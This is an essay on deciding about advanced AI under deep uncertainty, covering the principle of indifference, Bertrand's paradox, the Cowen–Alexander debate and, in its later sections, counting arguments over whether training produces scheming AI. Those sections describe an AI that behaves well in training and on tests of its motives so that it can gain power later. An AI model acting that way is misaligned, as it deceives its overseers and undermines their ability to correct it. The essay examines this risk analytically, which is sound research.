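# Deciding about advanced AI under deep uncertainty: equal weights, probabilities and robust choice

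## The decision about advanced AI and what is uncertain about it

Governments and the companies that develop artificial intelligence must decide whether to build systems far more capable than today's, and how fast. These systems might bring very large benefits or lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Nobody has built such systems before, so there is no record of how often they turn out well. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain, offers several methods for such cases, and different methods can lead to different choices even when the facts are the same.

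In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He also listed risks, including loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. In his view, not building AI deprives people of the benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes and sells the Claude models, so he has a stake in the decision, but many people with no such stake would describe the dilemma in much the same way.

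By late 2026 laboratories were already making this choice. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, disclosed on 30 November that the company was holding back the training of a new model. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* put the delay at six weeks or more. A day after the disclosure, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Amodei had called such a pause infeasible and undesirable.

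### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Much of the later writing on such choices goes back to a distinction that the economist Frank Knight (1921) made in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. He used "risk" for cases in which people can measure the chances and "uncertainty" for cases in which they cannot. He sorted judgments of probability by what supports them. Anyone can work out the chance of throwing a six from general principles. An insurer cannot do that for the chance that a particular building will burn down, but can count the fires among many similar buildings. A manufacturer who is thinking of enlarging a factory can do neither, because too few similar cases exist to tabulate. The manufacturer has to rely on an estimate and cannot measure how often such estimates are wrong.

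Advanced AI is much more like the factory than the die. To treat it as a risk in Knight's sense, someone would need a record of many societies that had built such systems and know how many came to harm.

Knight knew that the distinction is less sharp than it first looks. He wrote that nothing is absolutely unique, so anyone who accepts a loose enough likeness can always form a class of similar cases. One forecaster might put advanced AI in a class with nuclear power, another with all new technologies, and a third with the arrival of a more capable species, and each would get a different frequency of disaster. Knight also observed that business people in the manufacturer's position estimate a probability, judge how far to trust it, and act on both the estimate and that judgment. So a person can face uncertainty in Knight's sense and still have a probability in mind, and the dispute is about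 how much weight it deserves.

In Knight's account of insurance, an insurer need not know which house will burn, because the losses over many houses add up to a fairly predictable total. Knight thought the same was true to a lesser degree of a person's own decisions, since good and bad luck partly cancel over time. He made an exception for decisions that risk someone's whole fortune or life. A decision that risks existential catastrophe would be the same exception for everybody at once, because no later decisions could make up the loss.

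Deep uncertainty is a situation in which people can list possible futures but do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely they are. The term comes from operations research and engineering. *Deep uncertainty* (Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, 2013) gives a definition with two cases, which is quoted in *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical study of the field. In the first case, people can name several plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood. In the second, which is worse, "what is known is only that we do not know".

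In the scheme of Walker and colleagues, a planner who can rank futures by likelihood, even without saying how much likelier one is than another, faces a milder uncertainty than deep uncertainty. Individual forecasters do rank the futures for AI, and many publish exact percentages, but they disagree with one another. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the forecasts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND, an American policy research organisation. They concluded that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Differing definitions explained only part of the disagreement.

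The exchange between Amodei and Lifland fits that description. Lifland reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland himself thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, which would probably require an agreement with China. Both men follow the field closely, and a government that has to listen to both faces deep uncertainty even if each of them is confident. The methods differ, among other things, on whether the government should then discard the experts' numbers, average them or keep them as a range.

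### Likelihood, value and missing outcomes

"We don't know what AI will do" can mean that people do not know how likely the listed outcomes are. A minister may understand well what losing control of an AI system would involve but have no idea whether the chance of it happening is one in a hundred or one in two.

It can also mean that people do not know how good or bad an outcome would be. Suppose AI cures most diseases and leaves a handful of companies with more power than any government. Two people could be certain that this will happen and still disagree about whether to welcome it. Sarma and colleagues make the related point that decision-makers who accept identical forecasts may reach different conclusions. In their example, a government official and a venture capitalist may weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

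Finally, the list may be incomplete, which is a difficulty for any method that starts from a finished one. Many forecasts overestimated the Channel Tunnel's traffic because they left out budget airlines and how ferry operators would respond on price. Decision theorists call this unawareness, which Mogensen and Thorstad describe as failing to consider or conceive of some state of the world, action or outcome that matters to the decision. Knight also allowed for it, remarking that some occurrences are so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment.

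An analysis of a decision can omit options as easily as outcomes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI as a throw of "cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems and on whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. If he is right, asking only whether to build AI leaves out some of the most important options.

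Each of these gaps needs a different kind of work. Experiments on AI systems may help show how likely the outcomes are, and moral and political argument may help in judging how good or bad they would be. Asking a wider range of people what could happen may reveal missing outcomes. This work won't necessarily reduce uncertainty, since research sometimes turns up a possibility that nobody had considered.

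### Sign, credence, partition and expected value

The sign of an action is whether its overall effect is good (positive) or bad (negative) compared with not taking it. A flood wall that keeps one town dry and pushes the water into the next has a negative sign if the second town loses more than the first one gains.

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain is somewhat more likely than not tomorrow might have a credence of 0.6 that it will rain.

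A partition divides everything that could happen into cases that do not overlap and leave nothing out. "Rain tomorrow" and "no rain tomorrow" form a partition; "rain" and "wind" do not, because a day can have both or neither.

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the outcomes have values v₁, v₂, …, vₙ and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the expected value is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ. A bet on a fair coin that wins 10 on heads and loses 4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.

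The partition is the easiest of these to overlook. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, shows how much depends on it with a simplified study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The analysts asked what changes in rainfall and temperature would push the existing system's reliability, its chance of fully meeting demand in a given year, below 95%. Their answer split all possible climates into two states, which Helgeson labels "Too Dry" and "Wet Enough". Climate scientists then need to judge the chances of only two states instead of thousands, but "Too Dry" covers everything from a slight shortfall to a severe drought, and no single reliability figure fits them all.

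### The three-option table

The standard way to lay out a decision is a table with one row for each action and one column for each state of the world. Each cell gives the result of taking that action in that state. The table below does this for advanced AI, using invented numbers to show how good or bad each result is, with today's world at 0.

| | Safe anyway | Safe only with preparation | Unsafe either way |
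|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −400 | −400 |
| Delay and prepare | 80 | 80 | −400 |
| Do not build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Building now yields 100, the full benefit without delay, if advanced AI is safe anyway. It yields −400 if AI is safe only with preparation, because the developers skip the work that would have prevented a catastrophe. It also yields −400 if AI is unsafe either way, because no preparation could have prevented the catastrophe.

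Delaying to prepare yields 80 if AI is safe anyway. The preparation is unnecessary in that case, and the missing 20 represents the harm from waiting, such as deaths from diseases that an earlier system would have cured. Delaying also yields 80 if AI is safe only with preparation, in which case the wait prevents the catastrophe. If AI is unsafe either way, the result is −400, because the developers prepare, believe they are ready, build the system and fail.

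Not building yields 0 in every state. People keep everything they have today but never receive the benefits. The forgone benefits are the gap between 0 and the 80 or 100 they could have had.

Relative to the bottom row of the table, building AI could have positive or negative value. Building now has positive value if AI is safe anyway and negative value in the other two states. Delay has positive value unless AI is unsafe either way.

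The columns above describe what the technology requires, which is settled before anyone acts. The action then determines whether that requirement is met. Helgeson gives as an example of sound structuring that states and actions should be independent of each other, both causally and in their probabilities. If the columns were instead "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", their probabilities would depend on the row, since careful developers presumably cause fewer catastrophes than careless ones. The structure used here also partly answers Amodei's complaint about dice, because the chance of disaster now varies with what people choose to do.

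Several simplifications remain:

- "Safe only with preparation" covers cases in which the planned delay is long enough. If the developers wait two years and the problem needs ten, the world belongs under "unsafe either way". Lifland and Amodei would therefore distribute their credences over the columns differently even if they agreed on every technical fact about AI except how long the safety work takes.
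- The row "delay and prepare" ends with building, whatever the developers have learned in the meantime. If they could discover during the delay that AI is unsafe either way, they could stop and get roughly 0 instead of −400.
- The zeros for not building assume that nobody else builds. Amodei denies this when he warns of leaving AI to authoritarian powers, and anyone who shares his worry would put some other number there.
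- The size of the catastrophe is a judgment of value. The drop from 0 to −400 is four times the rise from 0 to 100, and a person who thinks extinction incomparably worse than any benefit is good would reject that ratio.

All three kinds of ignorance appear in this table. Its columns have no probabilities, the numbers in its cells are open to dispute, and a row or column may be missing.

The methods differ in how they get from such a table to a choice. Under the principle of indifference, a person with no evidence favouring any state gives each one the same probability. A person who maximises expected value estimates the probability of each state, then picks the action whose outcomes have the highest probability-weighted sum of values. With imprecise probabilities, the decision-maker uses a range of probabilities for each state, which may leave the choice open. Under maximin, the decision-maker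 chooses the action whose worst result is least bad. Under minimax regret, the decision-maker works out how far each action falls short of the best one available in each state, and chooses the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. In robust decision making, analysts test policies against many simulated futures and look for policies that perform acceptably in most of them.

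## Giving every possibility equal weight

The quickest way to put probabilities into the three-option table is to make them equal. With no evidence favouring any of the three columns, the principle of indifference gives each a credence of one third.

The idea goes back at least to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, whose *Essay on probabilities* grew out of a 1795 lecture. Laplace started from a set of cases that "we may be equally undecided about". He defined the probability of an event as the number of cases in which it happens divided by the total number of cases. Three of a die's six faces are even, so the probability of rolling an even number is 3/6.

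### The case for equal weights

Someone with no evidence about two outcomes could give one a credence of 0.7 and the other 0.3, but couldn't justify choosing those numbers over the reverse. Any good reason would be evidence, which the person doesn't have. Equal credences avoid this problem because swapping them changes nothing.

The philosopher Michael Huemer states the argument more precisely in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*. Suppose a probability measures how much reason a person has to believe something. Having more reason to believe A than B would be a reason to prefer A, so a person with no reason to prefer either has equal reason to believe both. Huemer thinks this is nearly true by definition, though he points out that it treats amounts of reason as a quantity. People who doubt that two limited bodies of evidence can always be compared this precisely can use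 a range of probabilities instead.

Most people who face a decision know something, but too little to fix every probability. Maximum entropy extends the principle of indifference to them. The physicist Edwin Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, counts it as one of two formal methods for setting probabilities where nobody has data on frequencies. The entropy of a set of probabilities is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ).

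The entropy of a set of probabilities is zero when one case is certain and highest when all the cases are equally likely. The method is to choose, from all the sets of probabilities that fit the evidence, the one with the highest entropy. If the only evidence is the list of cases, each case gets equal weight. If someone learns that a die's throws average 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, the probability of a one is about 0.05, and the probabilities rise with each number to about 0.35 for a six.

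Suppose a government accepts its advisers' estimate that "safe anyway" has a probability of one half, and knows nothing else about how likely the columns of the three-option table are. Maximum entropy keeps that estimate and splits the remaining probability evenly, giving one quarter to each of the other two columns. The expected values are then −150 for building now, −40 for delay and 0 for not building. Somebody still has to supply the list of cases, because the sum in the formula runs over that list.

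### Where equal weights work

Equal weights work very well for coins, dice and cards. *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902, English translation) gives the example of a large, very thin coin with perfectly similar faces. Turning the coin over changes nothing that could affect how it lands, so a credence of one half in heads is based on something people know about the coin. Anyone who doubts it can test it by throwing the coin a few hundred times.

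The economist John Maynard Keynes, who gave the principle its present name, showed how much knowledge such a judgment requires. A person drawing a ball from an urn of black and white balls assumes that colour doesn't affect which ball comes out. But if the person draws with a magnet, and the black balls are iron and the white ones tin, the ball drawn will be black. Before using equal weights, people have to decide that the visible differences between the cases are irrelevant, and the principle doesn't help them decide this.

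Equal weights can give accurate predictions for some processes even when nobody knows the details. The mathematician Henri Poincaré considered a wheel whose compartments alternate between two colours. Nobody knows how hard the operator will spin it, and the wheel may be more likely to stop in some stretches than in others. But if the chance of stopping changes smoothly around the wheel, every compartment has a neighbour of the other colour with almost the same chance, so the total chances of the two colours are nearly equal. Jaynes gives a similar example from physics. Physicists know a gas's average density and total energy but not how its molecules move, yet they have correctly predicted its viscosity by applying the principle of indifference to the possibilities.

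No one has identified such a symmetry in advanced AI. Turning a coin over swaps heads and tails and leaves everything relevant the same, but nobody can swap "safe anyway" and "unsafe either way" like that. Nor can anyone run the experiment a few hundred times to see how often each outcome occurs.

### Different partitions, different answers

Even with coins, people have disagreed about what to count. Suppose someone wants to know the probability of getting at least one head in two throws. Laplace counted four cases: two heads, a head then a tail, a tail then a head, and two tails. Three of them contain a head, so the answer is 3/4. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert had counted only three cases, because a head on the first throw makes a second throw unnecessary. Two of his three cases contain a head, which gives 2/3.

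Laplace answered that d'Alembert's three cases are not equally possible. A head on the first throw has a probability of 1/2, and each of the other two cases has a probability of 1/4. Adding the two cases that include a head gives 3/4 again. Laplace was right, but he used the probabilities of the single throws to show it. He conceded that when cases are not equally possible, working out how possible each one is is among the most delicate parts of the theory of probability.

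Keynes applied the objection to cases where no such knowledge is available. Suppose a person knows nothing about the colour of a book. "The book is red" and "the book is not red" then seem to have a probability of one half each. By the same reasoning, so do "the book is black" and "the book is blue". The probabilities of three mutually exclusive outcomes would then add up to more than one, which is impossible.

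He also imagined a person who knows nothing about the size or population of any country. This person would judge a stranger as likely to come from Great Britain as from France, and as likely to come from Ireland as from France, which makes the stranger twice as likely to come from the British Isles as from France. But the person could just as reasonably have started by comparing the British Isles with France, and would then have judged them equally likely.

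The best-known example is a problem that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. Someone draws a chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle, at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? If the circle has radius R, each side of the triangle lies R/2 from the centre, so the chord is longer than the side whenever it passes closer to the centre than that. Three ways of giving equal weight lead to three answers:

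- Give equal weight to every point on the rim. Put one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle. The corners cut the rim into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than the side only if its other end falls on the far arc. The probability is 1/3.
- Give equal weight to every distance between the chord and the centre. The distances run from 0 to R, and half of them are smaller than R/2. The probability is 1/2.
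- Give equal weight to every position of the chord's midpoint inside the circle. The midpoint has to fall within a smaller circle of radius R/2, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

A defender of equal weights can reply that some partitions are plainly silly. Huemer imagines a stranger with a playing card in his pocket. The chance that it is the four of clubs is 1/52. One could get 1/6 instead by dividing the possibilities into "three", "four" and "something else", then dividing "four" into "club" and "not a club", but hardly anyone would be tempted to do this. In Bertrand's problem, though, all three partitions look natural.

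### Attempts to find the right partition

Keynes proposed using the rule only for cases that cannot be divided into further cases of the same kind. This excludes "the British Isles", which divides into Great Britain and Ireland, and "not red", which divides into black, blue and the other colors. The restriction removes the contradictions, but largely by ruling out the calculation, because lengths, times and most descriptions of the future can always be divided again. Keynes accepted this because he believed that many probabilities have no numerical value. He thought the rival answers to Bertrand's problem were answers to different problems.

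Jaynes thought Bertrand's problem had one answer. Bertrand did not say which way the observer faces, how large the circle is or exactly where it lies, so if the problem has a definite answer, it cannot depend on any of them. Jaynes pictured long straws falling on a circle and considered changing each of these in turn.

Turning the observer round shows that direction does not matter. Changing the circle's size leaves only one family of answers, in which the chance that the chord's midpoint lies within a distance r of the centre is (r/R)^q, where R is the circle's radius and q is a positive number. This rules out the answer 1/3, whose distribution is not in the family. The answer 1/2 corresponds to q = 1 and 1/4 to q = 2. Moving the circle slightly to one side then leaves only q = 1, so the probability is 1/2.

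Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested this by throwing broom straws at a five-inch circle on the floor. The chord lengths from 128 successful throws matched the prediction. They matched because any other pattern would have to differ between one circle and the circle beside it, and a person who can barely hit the target cannot control the straws that finely. Jaynes wrote that a precise enough machine could toss the straws into any pattern on a given circle, so he was not claiming that ignorance makes things happen equally often.

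The answer also depends on how someone produces the chord. If a person picks each end by spinning a pointer fixed at the circle's centre, moving the circle also moves the pointer, and the probability is 1/3. Jaynes's method turns knowledge about symmetry into probabilities, but people still have to know or assume what kind of process they are dealing with.

Huemer would divide up the possibilities by finding the most basic cases, the ones that explain the others, and giving those equal weight. Suppose a person draws a marble that could be red, blue or green, and switches a lamp on only if it is red. If "on" and "off" get equal weight, the probability that the lamp is on is 1/2. If the three colors get equal weight, it is 1/3, which is surely better, because the marble's color determines whether the lamp is on.

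He makes the same point with an artificial brain that could be in any of 4 million physical states, of which 100,000 are painful. Giving equal weight to "painful", "pleasant" and "neutral" makes the probability of pain 1/3. But the physical state explains how the brain feels, so Huemer gives equal weight to the physical states instead and gets 0.025. His method also gives an answer when two ways of dividing the possibilities both look natural. Suppose Sue drives 100 miles and takes between one and two hours. The probability that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if every duration gets equal weight, but 2/3 if every average speed does. Her speed explains how long the trip took, so Huemer chooses 2/3.

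Huemer admits that some problems have no partition more basic than the others. In other problems, nobody knows what the most basic level is. For example, chemists might spread their credence evenly over arrangements of atoms, then discover that atoms have parts. Huemer suggests using the most basic level people know, and revising when they learn of a more basic one.

Repairs to the rule can also conflict. Huemer describes a newly discovered process that produces either A or B each time, under unknown laws. Someone who gives equal weight to every possible sequence of results will never learn from them, and still gives the next A a probability of 1/2 after 98 As in a row. If they instead give equal weight to every possible value of the underlying chance of A, the probability of another A after i As in a row is (i + 1)/(i + 2), or 99/100 after 98. Huemer favours starting from the chances, because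 he thinks the laws of nature explain the results. Keynes faced much the same choice with an urn of black and white balls in an unknown proportion. He gave equal weight to every possible arrangement of the individual balls, which matches equal weight for sequences. A government that has watched one AI system after another behave well would get opposite answers from these two careful versions of the rule about whether the run is evidence about the next system.

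### The three-option table with equal weights

If each column of the three-option table counts as one case and every case gets equal weight, building now has an expected value of (100 − 400 − 400)/3, or about −233. Delaying has (80 + 80 − 400)/3 = −80, and not building has 0. Not building therefore maximises expected value under these weights.

An analyst can change that by describing "safe anyway" in more detail. AI might be safe because systems absorb human values from the text they train on, because they never form aims of their own, or because people can always switch them off. Suppose the analyst writes down eight such stories and keeps one case for each of the other two columns, which makes ten cases. With 38 stories there are 40.

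| Kinds of "safe anyway" | Cases in all | Build now | Delay and prepare | Do not build | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −233 | −80 | 0 | Do not build |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 0 | Delay and prepare |
| 38 | 40 | 75 | 68 | 0 | Build now |

If "safe anyway" is divided into n kinds, building now is worth (100n − 800)/(n + 2) and delay is worth (80n − 320)/(n + 2). Not building is best when n is below 4, delay when n is between 4 and 24, and building now when n is above 24. The best choice changes with the number of kinds we list, even though the facts about AI stay the same.

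A pessimist can also change the result by dividing a possibility more finely. If they keep the 38 kinds of "safe anyway" but divide "unsafe either way" into nine kinds of disaster, building now is worth about −4 and delaying −10, so not building is best again.

Keynes would not apply the rule here, because every column divides into further cases of the same kind. Huemer would look for the facts that explain why AI turns out safe or unsafe, such as how training affects a system's aims and how well people can inspect the trained system. Nobody has a complete list of those facts, though some writers have tried to predict AI's behaviour by counting the goals it could acquire.

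### Cowen, Alexander and the alien starship

In March 2023 two well-known bloggers argued about what our ignorance of the future implies for AI. The economist Tyler Cowen opened the exchange with Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He wrote that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of what would follow, and that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", according to which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He considered existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine, and he favoured going ahead with AI.

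The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy, as he describes it, is to start from the claim that nobody can predict what will happen and conclude that everything will be fine. He had trouble working out the best version of Cowen's case, so he offered three readings of it:

- Very few things could kill humanity, so without strong evidence the estimate for AI should stay very low. Alexander's reply recalls Knight's point about classes of similar cases. A hundred major inventions have not killed humanity, but about a dozen times a more intelligent species has wiped out its predecessor.
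- There are perhaps 100 possible futures, and extinction is only one of them, so its probability is 1%.
- Nobody has proved that AI will kill everyone, so the probability is zero. Alexander compared this with doctors who took a lack of studies as a sign that the new coronavirus could not spread between people.

Alexander tested the equal-count reading by imagining that astronomers see an alien starship, 100 miles long, approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders in search of uranium. They might want to settle on Venus, or have died long ago. With dozens more ideas like these, "the aliens kill all humans" becomes one entry in a hundred, and a longer list could push it below half a per cent. He objected that the entries are neither equally specific nor equally likely. "The aliens want to study us" is a broad category, while the idea that their religion obliges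 them to give gingerbread to one civilisation every 555 galactic years is a very narrow story.

One passage in Cowen's post supports the equal-count reading. Cowen wrote that the risk from AI is on a par with other distant possibilities and so should not impress anyone. This compares a broad category with single scenarios. If 30 of 100 equally likely futures ended in existential catastrophe, each future would have a probability of 1%, but the probability of catastrophe would be 30%. Every specific scenario can be unlikely, as Cowen assumes, whether the total risk is tiny or enormous, so Alexander is right to reject this step.

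But this reading is unfair to the post as a whole. Cowen does not say how many futures there are or that they are equally likely, and most of his argument depends on neither claim. He points to earlier technologies, which did harm but which he thinks were well worth having. He suspects that people argue themselves into pessimism because destruction is much easier to describe than a future in which everything works together. He also thinks the status quo will end whatever anyone decides about AI. His appeal to earlier technologies is much closer to Alexander's reading based on how rarely things kill humanity. The reading that sets the risk at zero fits worst, because Cowen calls the risk distant, not impossible, and has helped fund AI safety work.

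The more serious weakness in Cowen's position is that he expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably. Someone who could foresee nothing about AI's long-term effects would have no better grounds for that forecast than for a pessimistic one. If the history of printing supports his optimism, then past cases are evidence about AI, and pessimists can cite past cases too.

### Why total ignorance does not mean fifty per cent

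Alexander ends by proposing that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, as with "are bloxors greeblic?", should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone who gives a different number needs a specific argument for it. But this rule again applies the principle of indifference, this time to the two answers "yes" and "no". Alexander's complaint about the starship list therefore applies here too, because "no" may cover far more possibilities than "yes".

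The three-option table shows the same problem Keynes found with the colour of the book. Someone could be asked separately whether AI is safe anyway, whether it is safe only with preparation, and whether it is unsafe either way. If they are totally uncertain about each question and follow Alexander's rule, they will answer 50% every time, and the probabilities will add up to 150%.

The difficulty is hard to see with nonsense words, because nobody can think of what a bloxor might be if it is not greeblic. Keynes asked whether every statement in Arabic has an even chance of being true for people who know no Arabic, and he thought it useless to discuss the probability of words that mean nothing to a person. People do understand the claim that AI will cause human extinction, so they have something to reason from.

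Alexander himself does not use the 50% rule for AI. He puts the chance of extinction at 33% and says he reached that figure by thinking about the question a great deal. He objects that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean 33%, 5 to 10% or 1%, and that Cowen does not argue for any of them. This objection does not depend on the bloxor example, and it applies equally to anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% on the grounds that nobody knows.

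### Listing scenarios to notice them or to weigh them

The starship list would still be useful for planning. If the aliens might want uranium, someone should work out how much to offer, and if the ship might be empty, someone should plan how to board it. The list can be long and uneven, because including the gingerbread story, though it is useless for planning, does not make a massacre any less likely.

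Lists of AI scenarios help engineers decide what to test and officials decide what to prepare for. They also help people notice the kind of outcome that the Channel Tunnel's forecasters overlooked. But it is a mistake to treat the number of good or bad outcomes on a list as a measure of how likely they are. Cowen's warning about pessimism applies here, because people who find disasters easy to describe will list many of them. An enthusiast who is good at inventing uses for AI could just as easily fill the list with good outcomes.

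Noticing a new scenario can change a probability if there is a reason for the change. A forecaster who thinks of budget airlines should expect less traffic through the tunnel, because airlines will take some of the passengers, but one who divides "passengers take the ferry" into morning and evening ferries has learned nothing about the tunnel. Similarly, someone who begins with a probability of one third for "safe anyway" and then merely describes 38 ways it could be true should leave the total at one third. Each of the 38 gets 1/114 on average, and the expected values stay at −233, −80 and 0. The original one third also needs evidence, because it came from counting three column headings.

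## Counting possible goals to predict whether AI will be dangerous

A long list of possibilities made disaster look unlikely in the starship story, but counting possibilities can also make disaster look likely. Several writers on AI safety have argued that an AI system could acquire any of a great many goals in training, that most of them would make it dangerous, and that people should therefore expect a dangerous system. This is a counting argument, in which someone infers that an outcome is likely because more possibilities lead to it than to its alternatives.

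An AI's goals are uncertain because developers do not write them into the system. A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers give the network tasks and score its answers. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, then changes the parameters slightly to improve the score. The score depends only on what the network does, so two networks with different goals can score equally well.

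An AI is scheming if it behaves well in training in order to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2023) compares such an AI to a politician on the campaign trail who claims to care deeply about a voter's pet issue. To scheme, an AI must understand that it is in training and what the training rewards, care about something beyond the task at hand, and expect that scoring well now will give it, or other AIs, more power later. A schemer would also behave well on tests of its motives, so testing may not reveal it. This is partly why Carlsmith thinks theoretical arguments are worth examining, though he would prefer experimental evidence.

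### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. A system that wants gold coins will score well. So will one that wants round gold objects, if coins are the only such objects it meets in training, and so will one that wants the reward itself. All of these goals are closely tied to what the developers score. A schemer, by contrast, could want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because collecting coins now would help it get any of them later. Carlsmith builds the argument from this contrast:

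1. A system that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training.
2. A schemer can score well with a very wide range of long-term goals, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue them.
3. So there are more possible schemers that score well than possible non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. The step from 3 to 4 uses the principle of indifference again, treating possible systems as the cases.

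He sets out the argument but does not rely on it. Suppose Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and nobody knows what food Bob likes. Bob may prefer Mexican food, so we can't conclude that he is ten times as likely to have eaten Chinese food last night. Similarly, training may favour one kind of system over another, however many possible systems there are of each kind.

Carlsmith also shows that a lopsided count may matter little. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but factories can still build one because they don't arrange the parts at random. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for each goal that isn't schemer-like. A random choice among them would almost certainly produce a schemer. But if one step of training can halve the number of remaining goals, 100 steps that work against schemers are enough to cancel the ratio. Carlsmith understands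 from an informal conversation that a very large training run may take more than a million steps.

Carlsmith is moved by the version he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming and still score well, so without a strong reason to think training won't produce a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals matters only because it means that scheming doesn't depend on one odd coincidence. He contrasts this with an AI that behaves well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises. That would require one particular goal, and he wouldn't give the possibility much weight merely because nobody has ruled it out.

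He admits that the hazy argument is informal and unprincipled. He suspects that he finds it persuasive partly because the people around him take scheming seriously.

Carlsmith doesn't give separate probabilities for the strict and hazy versions of the counting argument. He writes that a substantial part of his credence in scheming comes from something like the counting argument, and that he gives the hazy version more weight than the strict one. His overall estimate is about 25%, a number he says comes from his gut. It is for a somewhat better-than-human system that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and was trained with the standard methods of 2023 on long and varied real-world tasks. If he had relied on the strict argument, with a ratio like 2¹⁰⁰ to one, his estimate would have been very close to 100%.

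### The same argument about memorisation

The best-known attack on this reasoning is *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), by the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. It uses an argument of the same form to reach a conclusion known to be false.

A network overfits when it reproduces the answers in its training data but does badly on new questions. To generalise, or do well on new questions, a network has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can answer them in almost any way. So more possible networks overfit than generalise, and, other things equal, training should produce one that overfits.

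Belrose and Pope work this out for an experiment in which researchers trained networks to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million pairs of numbers, and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. A function here is a list of answers, one for each pair, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions, a number with about 430 million digits. The training data contained 992 problems. That leaves 19,999^99,999,008 functions that get every training problem right, and nearly all of them give nonsense for the other problems. The share that gets more than half of the new problems right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to calculate. The trained networks nevertheless generalised to new problems.

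The counting argument also conflicts with the finding that, in practice, wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones. It implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions, most of them useless.

Belrose and Pope cite an experiment showing that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on data outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training on the same task produced a network that scored 98.5%, even though there were bad networks with similar parameter values.

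This is strong evidence against the strict argument. Training does not pick at random from the functions that fit the data, and assuming that it does leads to extremely bad predictions.

### Whether goals are the right thing to count

Belrose and Pope conclude that both counts misuse the principle of indifference, which they think is invalid in general. But they also consider whether Huemer's restriction, which gives equal weight only to the most basic cases, could save the count of goals. It could do so if an AI's goal explained its behaviour the way the marble's colour explained the lamp. The goal would then be something like a setting in one part of the system that the rest of the system worked to achieve. In that case, a count of goals might be sound even though a count of behaviours was not.

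They doubt that AI systems work like this. Engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for its task than by joining separately trained parts. A system able to serve any goal would also have to store a lot of knowledge that it never needs for its present goal. They think a goal is mainly a label that people give to an existing pattern of behaviour.

Even a stored objective might not be a goal in the ordinary sense. In one of Belrose and Pope's examples, a hospital's planning program collects possible plans for an operation and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the planning program searched through vastly more plans, they would expect it to find ones that confuse the rating program, such as having staff clean the operating room for ever and never operate. They would not expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling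 all surgery.

Carlsmith, who now works on the values of Anthropic's Claude models, replies that people do have goals in a stronger sense. Someone books a flight to New York because they want to be in New York and can see how the flight will get them there. An AI that plans this way could scheme, whether or not its goal is in a separate part of the network. His estimate of 25% already assumes such a system, so someone who accepts the estimate but thinks such systems are unlikely should put the overall chance of scheming below 25%.

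### Counting parameters instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose work on scheming is a major source for Carlsmith, argues that a sound count would be of parameter settings, or of the algorithms a network could carry out, rather than of functions as in the parody. Training adjusts parameters, and many settings can produce the same function.

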